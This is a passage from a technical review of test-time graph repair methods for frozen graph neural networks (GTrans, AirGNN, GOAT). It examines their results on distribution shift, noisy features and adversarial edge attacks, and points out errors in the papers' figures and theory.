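The clearest gains were 3.1 points for the GCN on Cora and 1.8 points for GraphSAGE on Photo. In both cases GTrans removed more than a third of the errors. GAT gained 1.6 points on Cora. The GCN's gain of 0.3 points on Photo is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.0, and GPR hardly changed on either graph.

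GTrans lowered accuracy in only one case in the table, GraphSAGE on Cora. The drop was only 0.2 points, but it increased the error rate by two thirds, from 0.33% without adaptation to 0.55% with it. Effects this small may not be stable. When Zhang, Li and colleagues reran GTrans in *Avoiding Structural Pitfalls* (2025), it slightly improved GraphSAGE on Cora and slightly worsened GAT.

Changing the backbone made a bigger difference than correcting the features. On Cora, an unadapted GraphSAGE scored 8 points higher than an unadapted GCN and 5 points higher than a GCN with GTrans. GraphSAGE could score near-perfectly because the labels come from a random network.

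The details of the GCN also matter. On Cora, the unadapted GCN scored 23 points higher here than in the GRM experiments, where it scored 68.2%. EERM scored more than 4 points below the unadapted GCN, although it had beaten ordinary training in its own paper. Jin and colleagues note that their code normalises the GCN's adjacency matrix and EERM's does not, which may partly explain these differences. Without normalisation, a node with many neighbours gets much larger hidden values than a node with few. GTrans thus started from a network that had lost much less accuracy to the shift, so its 3-point gain is weak evidence of how much it would improve a GCN that scores 68%.

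Jin and colleagues gave SR-GNN more information than GTrans. SR-GNN had the unlabelled test graphs during training, along with the labelled training graph, while GTrans had no access to the training data. With the GCN as backbone, the two still performed similarly. SR-GNN scored 94.1% on Cora, slightly below GTrans, and 94.6% on Photo, slightly above.

The paper also includes four datasets with more natural shifts. With a GCN, GTrans raised the score by 3 points on ogb-arxiv and by 5 points of F1 on Elliptic, a network of financial transactions whose test data come from later periods. The gains were about half a point or less on FB-100 and Twitch-E, where the test graphs are social networks from other communities. Across all six datasets and four backbones, GTrans improved 20 of 24 scores. Three of the four declines were on FB-100, and the largest was 0.6 points.

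### Other surrogate losses

The same optimisation of features and edges can use any loss that does not require labels. Jin and colleagues compared several, with a GCN as the backbone:

| Surrogate loss | Cora | Photo |
|---|---|---|
| None (unadapted) | 91.59 | 93.79 |
| Edge reconstruction | 91.37 | 93.77 |
| Prediction entropy | 91.54 | 93.67 |
| Feature denoising | 91.41 | 93.97 |
| AD-GCL | 92.38 | 94.96 |
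| GTrans's contrastive loss | 94.66 | 94.13 |

Edge reconstruction favours similar representations for linked nodes. Feature denoising, from SLAPS, trains a separate network to remove artificial noise from the features. AD-GCL is a contrastive method that learns which edges to drop instead of dropping them at random.

On Cora, only the two contrastive losses helped. The others slightly lowered accuracy, even though they allowed the same changes to the graph, so gradient descent on the data also needs the right loss. Minimising entropy, as Tent does, did not help on either graph.

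The best loss also depends on the dataset. AD-GCL did best on Photo. Edge reconstruction did best on ogb-arxiv, with 44.9% against 41.6% for the contrastive loss, though its scores varied by about 4 points between runs. Without labels, a user cannot tell which loss suits a particular test graph.

How GTrans creates the positive pairs matters less. Dropping 5% of the edges instead of 50% gave 95.1% on Cora and 94.4% on Photo, a little better than the main results. Dropping nodes or sampling parts of the graph also gave about 95% on Cora and between 94.2% and 94.5% on Photo.

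### Features or edges?

Jin and colleagues tested the feature changes and the edge changes separately, but only on graphs with corrupted features or attacked edges. They found that repairing these graphs mainly requires changing whichever was damaged, the features or the edges. When 30% of Cora's test nodes had random features, changing the edges alone raised the GCN's accuracy from 36.4% to 37.0%, changing the features alone raised it to 67.4%, and doing both raised it to 67.3%. On ogb-arxiv, after an attack that altered 25% of the edges, changing the features alone raised accuracy from 19.6% to 58.8%, changing the edges alone raised it to 60.2%, and doing both raised it to 63.0%.

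These figures do not apply to the EERM graphs. In the corruption and attack experiments, the test graph was a damaged copy of the training graph, so GTrans could add the classification error on the labelled training nodes to its loss. The EERM test graphs have no labelled nodes, and the paper does not test features and edges separately on these graphs.

The closest evidence comes from varying the edge budget on ogb-arxiv, where the data shift over time. The unadapted GCN scored 38.6%. GTrans scored 40.5% when it could delete 0.5% of the edges and 41.7% when it could delete 20%. It achieved more than half of its gain while deleting almost no edges, so the feature changes probably accounted for most of the improvement, though larger budgets still added about a point.

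### The case for changing data instead of weights

Jin and colleagues argue that changing the data can correct errors that changing the weights cannot. They consider a network that averages each node's features with its neighbours' and then applies a trained function. In their example, two nodes from different classes have averages of 0.45 and 0.53. An attacker adds an edge that changes the second average to 0.45. The trained function now receives the same input for both nodes, so it must give them the same label whatever its weights, and at least one prediction is wrong. Deleting the added edge restores the two averages, and changing the features could also separate the nodes.

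The argument correctly shows that a good change to the data exists, but not that minimising an unlabelled loss will find it. The contrastive loss contains no labels, so if the two nodes exchanged labels, GTrans would make the same changes, which could not be right in both cases. GTrans can succeed only if something else in the graph, such as the nodes' own features before averaging, indicates which label belongs to which node.

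By the same reasoning, some change to the features and edges would also make every prediction wrong. On Cora, ΔX contains over 80 times as many adjustable numbers as the two-layer GCN has weights, so the surrogate loss has to rule out many more bad solutions.

Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2025), in *Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?*, faced the same problem with edges. When they removed edges between nodes of different classes from a test graph of recent papers, a frozen network became more accurate, but choosing those edges directly requires the test labels. Their method therefore trains a separate network on the labelled training graph to predict which edges join nodes of the same class, and uses its predictions to decide which test edges to delete. This gives the correction information about classes that GTrans lacks, but someone with access to the training labels has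 to train the separate network.

To compare the two approaches, Jin and colleagues used GTrans's loss to update the GCN's weights instead of the graph. Under distribution shift, both approaches generally helped, and the results were so close that they found it "hard to give a definite answer on which strategy is better". When some nodes had random features, updating the graph was better on three of four datasets. This fits their argument, since they say that nodes with equal averages and different labels arise from attacks and abnormal features, neither of which is present in the EERM graphs.

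For shifts like those in the EERM graphs, the reasons to change the data rather than the model are mainly practical. The network's owner can keep one set of weights for all test graphs, and GTrans, unlike Tent, does not depend on batch normalisation. But GTrans must compute gradients through the network, so unlike FRGNN it cannot run on a model that only returns predictions.

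## Repairing corrupted features and attacked edges

GTrans raised a GCN's accuracy by 3 points on the EERM version of Cora. The gain was 31 points on the original Cora when random numbers replaced the features of some test papers, and 43 points on ogb-arxiv after an attack on the edges. In the last two experiments, the loss also included the classification error on the training nodes, which GTrans could not use on the EERM graphs.

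### What a defence has to assume

Under a natural distribution shift, the new data are correct but different. Recent papers, for example, use different words from older ones, so their features have no uncorrupted version to restore. A defence must assume that the new features are still related to the old labels, and that it can recover this relationship by minimising its surrogate loss.

Some records are corrupted by accident, for instance when a program extracts the text of a web page badly. Each damaged record has a correct value. Because the damage is not deliberate, the errors may point in different directions, and undamaged neighbours may carry enough information to correct them. A defence still has to distinguish damaged records from unusual ones.

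An attacker chooses changes that cause mistakes. Averaging four values cuts the variance of independent errors to a quarter, but an attacker who can move one of the four by 4 moves the average by 1, in whichever direction does the most harm. Message passing also carries the effect along the edges, so one well-chosen change can alter a prediction far away in the graph, as *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes. A defence has to assume a limit on how much the attacker can change and make some assumption about what the attacker knows, including whether the attacker knows the defence.

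### Random features on test nodes

Jin and colleagues trained networks on the ordinary versions of Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and ogb-arxiv. At test time, they randomly picked between 10% and 40% of the test nodes and replaced each of those nodes' features with a draw from a standard normal distribution. They left the edges unchanged.

GTrans could change features much more here than on the EERM graphs. The highest learning rate for features was 1 instead of 0.005, with up to 16 feature updates, so a feature could move by up to about 16, more than enough to cancel noise of size 1. The table shows the GCN's accuracy on all test nodes when 30% of them were noisy, with each part of the loss used separately and then together.

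| Graph | No repair | Contrastive loss only | Training labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 36.35 | 48.71 | 66.77 | 67.29 |
| Citeseer | 39.26 | 45.41 | 54.97 | 52.54 |
| Pubmed | 62.72 | 65.49 | 66.56 | 70.55 |
| ogb-arxiv | 44.29 | 46.70 | 64.60 | 64.64 |

The paper is inconsistent about the GCN's starting point on Cora. A separate table, on moving repaired graphs between networks, lists the GCN at 44.29% before repair and 67.36% after, a gain of 23 points, but the text reports a gain of 31.0. The text is almost certainly right, because 67.36 − 36.35 = 31.0, and 44.29 is the paper's figure for ogb-arxiv. The same row shows AirGNN, a network designed for abnormal features, rising from 58.51% to 72.68% on Cora. If the whole row came from ogb-arxiv by mistake, that starting value is wrong too.

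Most of the additional errors on Cora were on papers whose own features were intact. Accuracy was 15.8% on the noisy papers and 36.35% overall, so it must have been about 45% on the other 70% of the test papers. A GCN normally gets about 81% on this graph. After repair, accuracy was 63.9% on the noisy papers and about 69% on the intact ones.

Most of the recovery came from the training labels. On Cora, the contrastive loss alone recovered 12 points and the labels alone recovered 30. On ogb-arxiv, where 54% of the nodes are training nodes, they recovered 2 and 20 points respectively. Adding the contrastive loss to the labels helped substantially only on Pubmed, which has 60 training labels.

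The labels may help for a reason other than undoing the noise. Gradient descent on the training error changes the features of nodes near a labelled node so that the labelled node gets the right class. In a graph with strong homophily, this pushes the neighbours' features towards that class, which is usually also their own. This would help undamaged nodes too, much as FRGNN's prototypes do. Running GTrans with the training labels on clean Cora would show how much of the 31 points comes from repair and how much from label information, but the tests start at 10% noisy nodes.

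### AirGNN: limiting the pull of a node's own features

Averaging over neighbours can repair a corrupted feature. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual*, gave random features to 10% of Cora's nodes and varied the number of rounds of message passing. In networks that only average, extra rounds greatly improved accuracy on the noisy nodes at first, then lowered it as all the nodes became alike. Accuracy on normal nodes began to fall after fewer rounds.

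Many networks avoid this decline with a residual connection, which mixes some of a node's original values back in at every round. APPNP does it as follows:

hᵢ = (1 − α)yᵢ + αzᵢ

where

- zᵢ holds node i's own values, which a small neural network computes from its features without using the edges.
- yᵢ is the weighted average of the current values at node i and its neighbours.
- α is a fixed number, the same for every node.

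The residual connection let normal nodes benefit from many rounds, but it also kept feeding the noise back into noisy nodes. No single α suits both groups. AirGNN therefore gives each node its own weight:

hᵢ = βᵢyᵢ + (1 − βᵢ)zᵢ, with βᵢ = max(1 − c/‖yᵢ − zᵢ‖, 0)

The constant c depends on one setting, λ, and equals 0.5 when λ = 0.5. With c = 0.5, a node whose own values lie at distance 0.4 from the local average has β = 0 and keeps its own values. At distance 1, β is 0.5, so the result lies halfway between the node's own values and the local average. At distance 100, β is 0.995, so the node's own values get very little weight.

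However extreme a node's own features are, the formula lets them pull the result at most c away from the local average. With c = 0.5, the pull is 0.5 at distance 1 and still 0.5 at distance 100. In APPNP with α = 0.1, it grows from 0.1 to 10 over the same range. The pull is capped because AirGNN's objective penalises the distance between a node's input and output, whereas APPNP's penalises the squared distance. A median resists outliers better than a mean for the same reason.

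After training on Cora with 10% noisy nodes, Liu and colleagues found that the average weight on a node's own values, 1 − β, was 0.002 for noisy nodes and 0.076 for normal ones. When an attacker instead chose up to 80 features to change on each of 40 nodes, the average was 0.013 for attacked nodes and 0.078 for normal ones. The attacker's changes were evidently harder to tell from normal variation than random ones.

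AirGNN relies on homophily, since it treats a node's disagreement with its neighbours as a sign of damage, even when the node's features are correct but unusual. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its performance is unclear on graphs where neighbours tend to differ, and that they did not test it with features and edges damaged together. AirGNN also has to be trained as a network itself, so it cannot help someone who already has a frozen GCN. GTrans can, and in Jin and colleagues' noise experiments it brought a GCN to about the same accuracy as AirGNN or higher.

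### Using a repaired graph with another network

A repair could work by exploiting quirks of the network used to make it. To test this, Jin and colleagues repaired the Cora graph, with 30% of its nodes noisy, using one frozen network and then classified its nodes with another. Each column of figures below is for one repaired graph.

| Network used to classify | Repaired with GCN | Repaired with APPNP | Repaired with AirGNN | Repaired with GAT |
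|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 67.36 | 67.87 | 68.00 | 54.85 |
| APPNP | 70.65 | 70.39 | 70.37 | 60.37 |
| AirGNN | 70.84 | 69.59 | 72.68 | 65.22 |
| GAT | 58.62 | 64.46 | 64.93 | 54.60 |

The GCN did slightly better on graphs that APPNP and AirGNN had repaired than on those it had repaired itself, and GAT did 10 points better on AirGNN's repaired graphs than on its own. The new features therefore carry class information that several networks can use. GAT's repairs were the worst for every network, including GAT, so it may help to repair a graph with one network and classify with another.

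On three of the four noisy graphs, changing the data worked better than changing the weights, probably because all nodes share the weights. Each noisy node has its own random error, and no single change to W can cancel hundreds of different errors without affecting the intact nodes. GTrans can adjust each node separately. This ability matters less on the EERM graphs, where the shift has a common source.

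### Attacked edges

For the attack experiment, Jin and colleagues used an existing algorithm that changes a set share of ogb-arxiv's edges to increase a network's errors. They applied it after training, and only to the test graph. They compared GTrans with several defences, including GCNJaccard, which deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. GCNJaccard measures similarity by dividing the number of words two papers share by the number that appear in either (their Jaccard similarity). Two papers with ten words each and four in common score 4/16 = 0.25, so GCNJaccard would delete an edge between them if the threshold were 0.3. Jin and colleagues chose the threshold at test time, using the training and validation labels.

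| Edges changed | GCN | GAT | GCNJaccard | GTrans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57.47 | 64.56 | 65.01 | 66.29 |
| 15% | 38.04 | 58.96 | 61.83 | 64.40 |
| 25% | 19.58 | 55.86 | 59.17 | 62.95 |

GTrans did best at every attack level, and its lead over GCNJaccard grew from 1.3 to 3.8 points. Comparing the defences with the bare GCN overstates their benefit, though, because GAT, which has no special protection, still scored 36 points more than the GCN at the highest level. The attack was probably aimed at the GCN, and much of its effect did not transfer to GAT, which weighs neighbours differently.

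The contrastive loss was more useful here than against noisy features. At 25%, the loss alone raised accuracy to 52.6% without any labels. The training labels alone raised accuracy to 61.6%, and the two together gave the 62.95% in the table. That makes sense, because the loss discourages representations that depend on a few particular edges.

Jin and colleagues also counted which edges each method removed after a 20% attack. The counts below are in thousands and include each edge twice, once per direction.

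| | Clean graph | Attacked graph | After GCNJaccard | After GTrans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edges | 2,316 | 2,778 | 1,754 | 1,945 |
| False edges present | 0 | 463 | 118 | 108 |
| Genuine edges missing | 0 | 0.6 | 679 | 479 |
| Homophily | 0.654 | 0.548 | 0.636 | 0.689 |

According to the paper, GTrans removed 77% of the adversarial edges and 30% of the existing ones. The first figure is correct (355,000 of 463,000), but the second is a share of all edges in the attacked graph, including the adversarial ones. GTrans removed about 21% of the genuine edges, and GCNJaccard 29%.

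That 30% is also the budget Jin and colleagues set for edge deletions, so GTrans stopped because it reached the limit, not because no suspicious edges remained. More than half of the edges it deleted were genuine. Homophily ended up higher than in the clean graph, so many of these genuine citations must have joined papers from different subjects. Without them, the graph suits a classifier that averages over neighbours better than the original did, but someone who needed the true citations could not use it.

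Neither method adds edges. Goel and Kanniainen (2026), in *Topology-Aware Gaussian Graph Repair for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, point out that deleting edges cannot restore missing ones and may further weaken an incomplete graph. Their method links each node to a few others with similar features and lowers the weight of doubtful edges. It made GCNs more robust to random edge additions and deletions. However, it repairs the graph before training, so a frozen network would not benefit in the same way.

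### How realistic is the noise?

The random features on Cora don't resemble those of any real paper. A paper with 20 of the 1,433 dictionary words has a feature vector of length √20 ≈ 4.5. A vector of 1,433 draws from the standard normal distribution has a length of about √1433 ≈ 38, and about half its entries are negative. One such neighbour can outweigh all the others in an average, which explains why intact papers were affected so much. A one-line check for values other than 0 and 1 would find every damaged paper on Cora, so the experiment provides little evidence about damage that is hard to recognise.

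Noise in proportion to the features does far less harm. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on clean graphs, froze the weights and then added Gaussian noise scaled to each feature's spread. A language model had computed each node's 768 features from its text. Even at the highest noise level, twice the feature's standard deviation, GAT lost only 1.3 points on average over Citeseer, Pubmed and two other graphs, so a correction method would have almost nothing to gain. The loss is small because the original signal is still present and independent errors largely cancel when a network sums over hundreds of features and several neighbours.

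OFA, a model built to handle many graph tasks at once, was less stable and lost 12 points from the same noise. Robustness to noisy features also did not guarantee robustness to missing edges. UniGraph2, another general-purpose model, lost 5.2 points from the feature noise but 1.4 when half the edges were missing.

Independent noise remains a common test, though it is probably the easiest kind of corruption for a graph neural network to handle. *Learning Graphs through Continuous Information Entropy Fields* (2026), for example, tests on Cora with Gaussian noise scaled to each feature and random changes to edges. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (Goel, Moriano and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of damage on synthetic graphs and on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Shifts in the feature distribution tended to do the most harm, along with feature noise combined with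 the deletion of edges at well-connected nodes. The task was community detection, so the ranking may differ for classification, but the harm from a distribution shift is what one would expect when a network averages features over neighbours.

### Noise that spreads to edges and labels

*Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (In, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) disputes a different assumption, that damage to node features does not spread to edges or labels. On a shopping site, fake reviews change a product's features. They may also lead customers to buy it with unrelated products, which creates false co-purchase edges. A program that assigns categories from reviews and purchases may then label the product wrongly.

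To imitate this on Cora and the Amazon graphs, In and colleagues:

1. pick 10%, 30% or 50% of the nodes and give each one random words, about as many as it had before
2. link each of these nodes to the nodes that its new features most resemble
3. redraw the labels of affected training and validation nodes from the mix of classes among their neighbours
4. add some random edges.

The second step undermines both simpler defences. GCNJaccard detects edges between nodes with dissimilar features, but these false edges join nodes with similar features. AirGNN detects nodes whose features differ from their neighbours', but a noisy node now has new neighbours with features like its own. The false labels would also cause errors in GTrans wherever it relies on training labels.

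AirGNN's accuracy on Cora fell from 85.0% on the clean graph to 71.5% when noise affected 30% of the nodes and 56.2% when it affected 50%. On Amazon-Photo, it fell from 93.5% to 57.8% at the highest noise level. DA-GNN, which In and colleagues propose, models how the noise spreads and tries to infer the clean edges and labels. At the highest noise level, it scored 69.7% on Cora and 87.6% on Amazon-Photo.

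They also built two graphs from real Amazon reviews, one of car products and one of garden products, and simulated 100 fraudsters who each post ten copied reviews on randomly chosen products. On the car products, the fake reviews and their consequences reduced AirGNN from 69.5% to 53.9% and DA-GNN, which was designed for this noise, from 79.3% to 61.4%.

All of these experiments include the noise during training, so they compare ways of training a network and do not test repairing a graph for a frozen network. The set-up would be easy to adapt by training on the clean graph and then applying the first, second and fourth steps to the test graph. Both the features and the edges given to GTrans could then be corrupted. Its contrastive loss would have particular difficulty with false edges between similar nodes, because they do little to make a representation unstable.

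### Attackers who anticipate the repair

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the attack was made before GTrans was applied and did not take it into account, but a real attacker may know which defence is in place. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) describes attacks designed for each of seven published defences. Every defence was less robust than its original paper had reported, and some did worse than an undefended GCN. According to the paper, almost no earlier work had tested defences this way.

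Fixed rules are the easiest defences to anticipate. An attacker who knows that GCNJaccard deletes edges between dissimilar nodes can evade it by adding only edges between similar nodes. The rule still helps somewhat by leaving the attacker fewer edges to choose from, but measuring that benefit requires a test in which the attacker takes the rule into account. GTrans has no fixed threshold, and its many updates and random sampling make its output harder to predict. Attacking it therefore takes more computation but remains possible.

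Some recent work does test defences against attackers who know them. *RGDM* (2026) presents a method that adds synthetic edges to a graph before training, and reports that it still improves robustness when the attacker knows the whole procedure. In that test, however, the attacker alters the graph after the repair, so the result shows how well the repaired graph withstands further changes. Test-time repair usually comes after the attack, and the test does not show whether an attacker could choose changes that the repair would leave in place. Guo and colleagues leave such attackers out of their 2026 benchmark.

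GTrans still needs to be tested against an attack that takes the repair into account, under the same limit on the number of edges changed. Such an attacker could always use the original attack, so GTrans's accuracy against the strongest attack of that size is at most 62.95%.

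## GOAT: correcting features with a low-rank adapter

More than half of the edges that GTrans deleted from the attacked ogb-arxiv graph were genuine citations. GOAT (Graph Optimization via Augmented Transformations) deletes no edges because it changes only the node features. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2025 for the same setting as GTrans, in which the network is frozen, the test graph is unlabelled and the training data is unavailable. At test time, GOAT trains a small extra network, called the adapter, to compute a feature correction ΔX from the test graph.

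### Why GOAT leaves the edges alone

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons not to change a graph's edges. There are a vast number of possible changes, and a bad choice can make the predictions worse. Edge changes also make it harder to trace why a prediction changed. The second reason is weaker, because on Cora GTrans can delete at most 264 edges, which a person could read through as a list of citations, while a feature correction consists of nearly 3.9 million numbers.

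Feature changes can replace edge changes only if they can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem from *Universal Prompt Tuning for Graph Neural Networks* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The method in that paper adapts a frozen network to a new task by adding a learned vector, called a prompt, to every node's features. According to the theorem, for any change to the features or edges, there is a prompt that has the same effect.

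The proof starts from a single linear layer and sums the representations of all nodes, so the equality holds only for the output of the whole graph. If two unconnected nodes with values 1 and 3 swap values, the sum is still 4. A prompt of zero therefore reproduces the swapped graph's output exactly, even though both nodes have the wrong value. *Does Graph Prompt Work?* (Wang, Sun and Cheng, 2024) extends the theorem to non-linear GCNs whose weight matrices have full row rank, but again only for whole-graph outputs.

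The theorem is false for node classification with a GCN. Two papers that cite each other and have no other links are a counterexample. Each has two edges, counting its self-loop, so the GCN gives both papers the average of their two feature vectors and therefore the same label, whatever their features are. If the papers belong to different classes, no ΔX can make both predictions right, but deleting the edge between them could.

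### Two kinds of collapse

The adapter can also fail by learning a trivial correction. In *constant collapse*, it turns every input graph into the same output. In *identity collapse*, it returns each graph unchanged, so ΔX is zero and the predictions don't change.

Jin and colleagues needed negative pairs in GTrans to stop all node embeddings from becoming alike. GOAT does not need them because it compares corrected embeddings with uncorrected ones, which stay fixed during optimisation and differ from node to node.

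### How the adapter produces ΔX

GOAT works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the test graph and delete a random 5% of the edges from each. Each copy is a subgraph that keeps all the nodes.
2. Use the adapter to compute a correction ΔX for each copy.
3. Run the frozen network, without its final classification layer, on each copy with and without the correction.
4. Compare the corrected embeddings of each copy with the uncorrected embeddings of the other, and update the adapter to reduce the loss.
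5. Repeat with new copies for up to 50 or 100 rounds.
6. Apply the adapter to the full test graph, add the resulting ΔX to the features, and run the whole network.

The adapter computes

ΔX = softmax(Q(EK)ᵀ/√d′) · (FV) · W_X, with Q = XW_Q, K = HW_K and V = HW_V

where

- H holds the node representations after the first layer of the frozen network, so it includes information from neighbours.
- W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_X are trained matrices. Q, K and V each have d′ columns, and Zhang and colleagues set d′ to 8.
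- E and F have one column per node but only a few rows. They combine all the nodes of the graph into a few *virtual nodes*.
- The softmax turns a node's similarity to each virtual node into weights that add up to 1.

Suppose two virtual nodes contribute 0.4 and −0.2 to one feature. A node with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 receives a correction of 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.22. A node with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 receives −0.14.

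The virtual nodes save time and memory because the adapter does not have to compare every node with every other. On a social network of about 4,000 nodes, the adapter with four virtual nodes scored the same as attention over the whole graph, ran 4.5 times as fast and used about a quarter of the memory. The adapter is much smaller than GTrans's ΔX, but it can be larger than the network itself. On Cora, with 20 virtual nodes, E and F together hold about 108,000 numbers, more than twice the number of weights in the two-layer GCN.

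Every correction passes through the eight columns of V, so ΔX has rank at most 8, and each node's correction is a mixture of the same eight feature patterns. Zhang and colleagues examined ΔX on large graphs and found that a few patterns dominate. They took this as evidence that a low-rank correction is enough, but the adapter can only produce low-rank corrections.

### The three loss terms

Write f(A, X) for the embeddings that the frozen network computes from edges A and features X, and let p and q be the two copies. The loss is

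L = αλ(L_s + L_c) + (1 − α)L_R

where α lies between 0 and 1, λ is positive, and the three terms are averages over the nodes and copies of the following quantities:

- *Matching*, L_s: ‖f(A_p, X + ΔX_p) − f(A_q, X)‖². This pulls the corrected embeddings of one copy towards the uncorrected embeddings of the other, so that they depend less on which edges are missing.
- *Consistency*, L_c: ‖f(A_p, X + ΔX_p) − f(A_p, X) − f(A_p, ΔX_p)‖². This favours corrections that have the same effect whether GOAT adds them before or after the network.
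- *Regularisation*, L_R: ‖f(A_p, ΔX_p)‖². This keeps the embedding of the correction itself small.

The paper's pseudocode has a different matching term, which adds the differences for the two copies before squaring the sum. If a node's uncorrected embeddings are 1.35 and 1.45 and ΔX is zero, the differences are −0.1 and 0.1, which cancel. The pseudocode's term is then zero, while the formula in the main text gives 0.01 for each copy. The pseudocode's version therefore rewards the identity collapse that GOAT is supposed to avoid. It is unclear which version Zhang and colleagues ran.

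### Averaging copies does not remove a shared error

Zhang and colleagues compare the matching loss to measuring the temperature of a room by averaging several noisy thermometers. The average is reliable if the readings scatter around the true temperature, but if every thermometer reads two degrees too high, the average will too.

Suppose a feature has risen by 0.4 on every node, and a node whose embedding should be 1 now has an embedding of about 1.4. After the random edge deletions, its embedding is 1.35 in the first copy and 1.45 in the second. The matching loss is lowest when the correction swaps these two values, which leaves their average at 1.4.

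Using more copies does not reduce this error. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average of the best corrected embeddings equals the average of the uncorrected ones, and that it approaches its long-run value at a rate of 1/√n for n copies. In the example, the long-run value is 1.4, not 1. The proof does not connect this value, which they call correct, to the labels or the training data, and instead assumes that the test graph is already right on average.

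The same analysis shows that, with unlimited copies, the matching loss is lowest when every copy has the same corrected embeddings, a constant collapse. Zhang and colleagues argue that this does not happen in practice because the corrected embeddings still differ when there are few copies. In the example, they differ only because 1.35 and 1.45 have swapped.

The matching loss can still reduce errors that depend on particular edges, but deleting 5% of the edges reveals few of these errors. For a Cora paper with four neighbours, there is a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that neither copy loses any of the paper's edges.

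### The consistency loss assumes an additive network

The consistency term is zero if f(A, X + ΔX) = f(A, X) + f(A, ΔX). This always holds for a linear network, but may not hold for one with ReLU. In the example, the right correction for a unit with the value 1.4 is −0.4. Applying ReLU to the corrected value gives ReLU(1.4 − 0.4) = 1, while applying it to the value and the correction separately gives ReLU(1.4) + ReLU(−0.4) = 1.4. The consistency term is therefore 0.4² = 0.16, even though the correction is perfect.

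If we ignore the small effect of the deleted edges, the matching loss is also 0.16, because the corrected embedding is 1 and its target is 1.4. With no correction, both terms would be 0. If the feature were 0.4 too low instead, the right correction would have a consistency loss of 0, but the regularisation term would be 0.16. In both cases, the loss is lower when a shared shift is left in place.

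Constants inside the network also break additivity, because f(A, X) + f(A, ΔX) contains them twice. Batch normalisation adds such constants, and three of the four backbones in the experiments use it. The embedding of ΔX = 0 is then generally not zero, so the adapter can reduce the regularisation term with a correction that offsets the constants, even if the graph has not shifted. Some of GOAT's corrections in practice may arise this way.

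### Results on Cora and Amazon-Photo

Zhang and colleagues tested GOAT on the EERM versions of both graphs, running each experiment eight times. The table gives the average accuracy over the test graphs and the standard deviation.

| Backbone and graph | Unadapted | GTrans | GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 93.92 ± 0.64 | 94.76 ± 1.94 | 94.79 ± 1.36 |
| GCN, Photo | 92.78 ± 1.34 | 94.32 ± 1.34 | 94.35 ± 1.32 |
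| GraphSAGE, Cora | 99.62 ± 0.09 | 99.81 ± 0.16 | 99.89 ± 0.10 |
| GraphSAGE, Photo | 87.79 ± 1.74 | 97.09 ± 1.13 | 92.54 ± 2.51 |
| GAT, Cora | 95.99 ± 0.88 | 95.46 ± 1.96 | 94.72 ± 2.83 |
| GAT, Photo | 94.92 ± 2.33 | 95.14 ± 0.70 | 94.69 ± 0.63 |
| GPR, Cora | 83.98 ± 1.72 | 92.70 ± 2.46 | 92.79 ± 2.74 |
| GPR, Photo | 84.81 ± 3.71 | 91.97 ± 0.84 | 91.98 ± 0.83 |

GOAT and GTrans are within 0.1 points of each other in five of the eight rows, so correcting features alone did about as well there as correcting both features and edges. The clearest difference is for GraphSAGE on Photo, where GOAT gained 4.8 points and GTrans gained 9.3. By Zhang and colleagues' significance test, GOAT never beat GTrans on these two graphs, and it beat the unadapted network only with GraphSAGE and GPR.

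On Cora, GOAT gained 0.9 points with the GCN, less than the standard deviation of its scores. With GAT, it lost 1.3 points, but its scores varied by 2.8 points, so neither change is firm evidence of an effect.

The largest gains, 8.8 and 7.2 points with GPR, are hard to attribute to GOAT's design because GTrans and GraphCTA, which also updates the weights, reached almost identical scores. The unadapted GPR in Jin and colleagues' experiments also scored about as high.

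According to the paper's text, GOAT improved GraphSAGE by 9.8% on Cora. In the table, GraphSAGE rises from 99.62% to 99.89%, and a network that starts at 99.62% cannot gain 9.8 points. The text also gives gains of 18.5% on Elliptic and 3.9% on ogb-arxiv, but the table gives 17.8 and 2.0 points. The text's figures for Cora and ogb-arxiv are closer to the results for GPR, which gained 8.8 and 3.9 points, so the text may mix up the two backbones.

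GOAT was much faster than GTrans on the largest ogb-arxiv test graph (0.3 seconds against 12.2) but slower on Photo (5.5 against 1.9). It also has more settings to tune, and Zhang and colleagues' search ranges allow 86,400 combinations, compared with 90 for GTrans under distribution shift. Because of this tuning, GOAT, like GTrans, depends on a labelled validation graph that resembles the test graph.

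### Which loss term produces the gain?

On Elliptic, the network of financial transactions, Zhang and colleagues added the loss terms one at a time, with a GCN as the backbone:

| Loss terms | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| Matching | −1.51% |
| Matching and consistency | +4.49% |
| All three | +5.28% |

The matching loss, which is meant to estimate the ideal embeddings, made the predictions worse when used alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instability and collapse, and see the other terms as necessary constraints. But a constraint that only kept ΔX small would bring the change in performance back towards zero, not to +4.49%. The consistency term must do something else on this graph that the theory does not explain.

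The pattern was different with GraphSAGE. The average gain over six datasets was 2.08 points with the matching loss alone, 2.15 with the consistency loss alone, 2.14 with the regularisation term alone and 2.32 with all three. The regularisation term gave 92% of the full gain without comparing the two copies, so comparing them seems to matter little for this backbone.

Neither experiment matches the main results, where GOAT gained 1.7 points with the GCN on Elliptic and an average of 4.8 points with GraphSAGE. The starting scores probably differed, which makes it harder to say how much each term contributes.

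Using more copies averages away the effect of individual edges, which seems to help only on some graphs. Going from 2 copies to 20 raised the F1 score on Elliptic from 52.2 to 56.8 but took over eight times as long. Accuracy on Cora with GAT rose from 92.5% to 93.1%, still below the unadapted network's 95.99% in the main results. On Twitch-E, a set of social networks, the extra copies made no difference.

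### Random edges on Cora

GOAT does not change edges, but it might still compensate for wrong ones. To test this, Zhang and colleagues deleted some of Cora's edges at random and added the same number of random new ones. At the 25% level, they deleted about 660 edges and added about 660. GOAT improved the GCN by an average of 2% at this level and GPR by about 0.5% at every level. Across the backbones and levels, the gains ranged from 0.5% to 2.5%.

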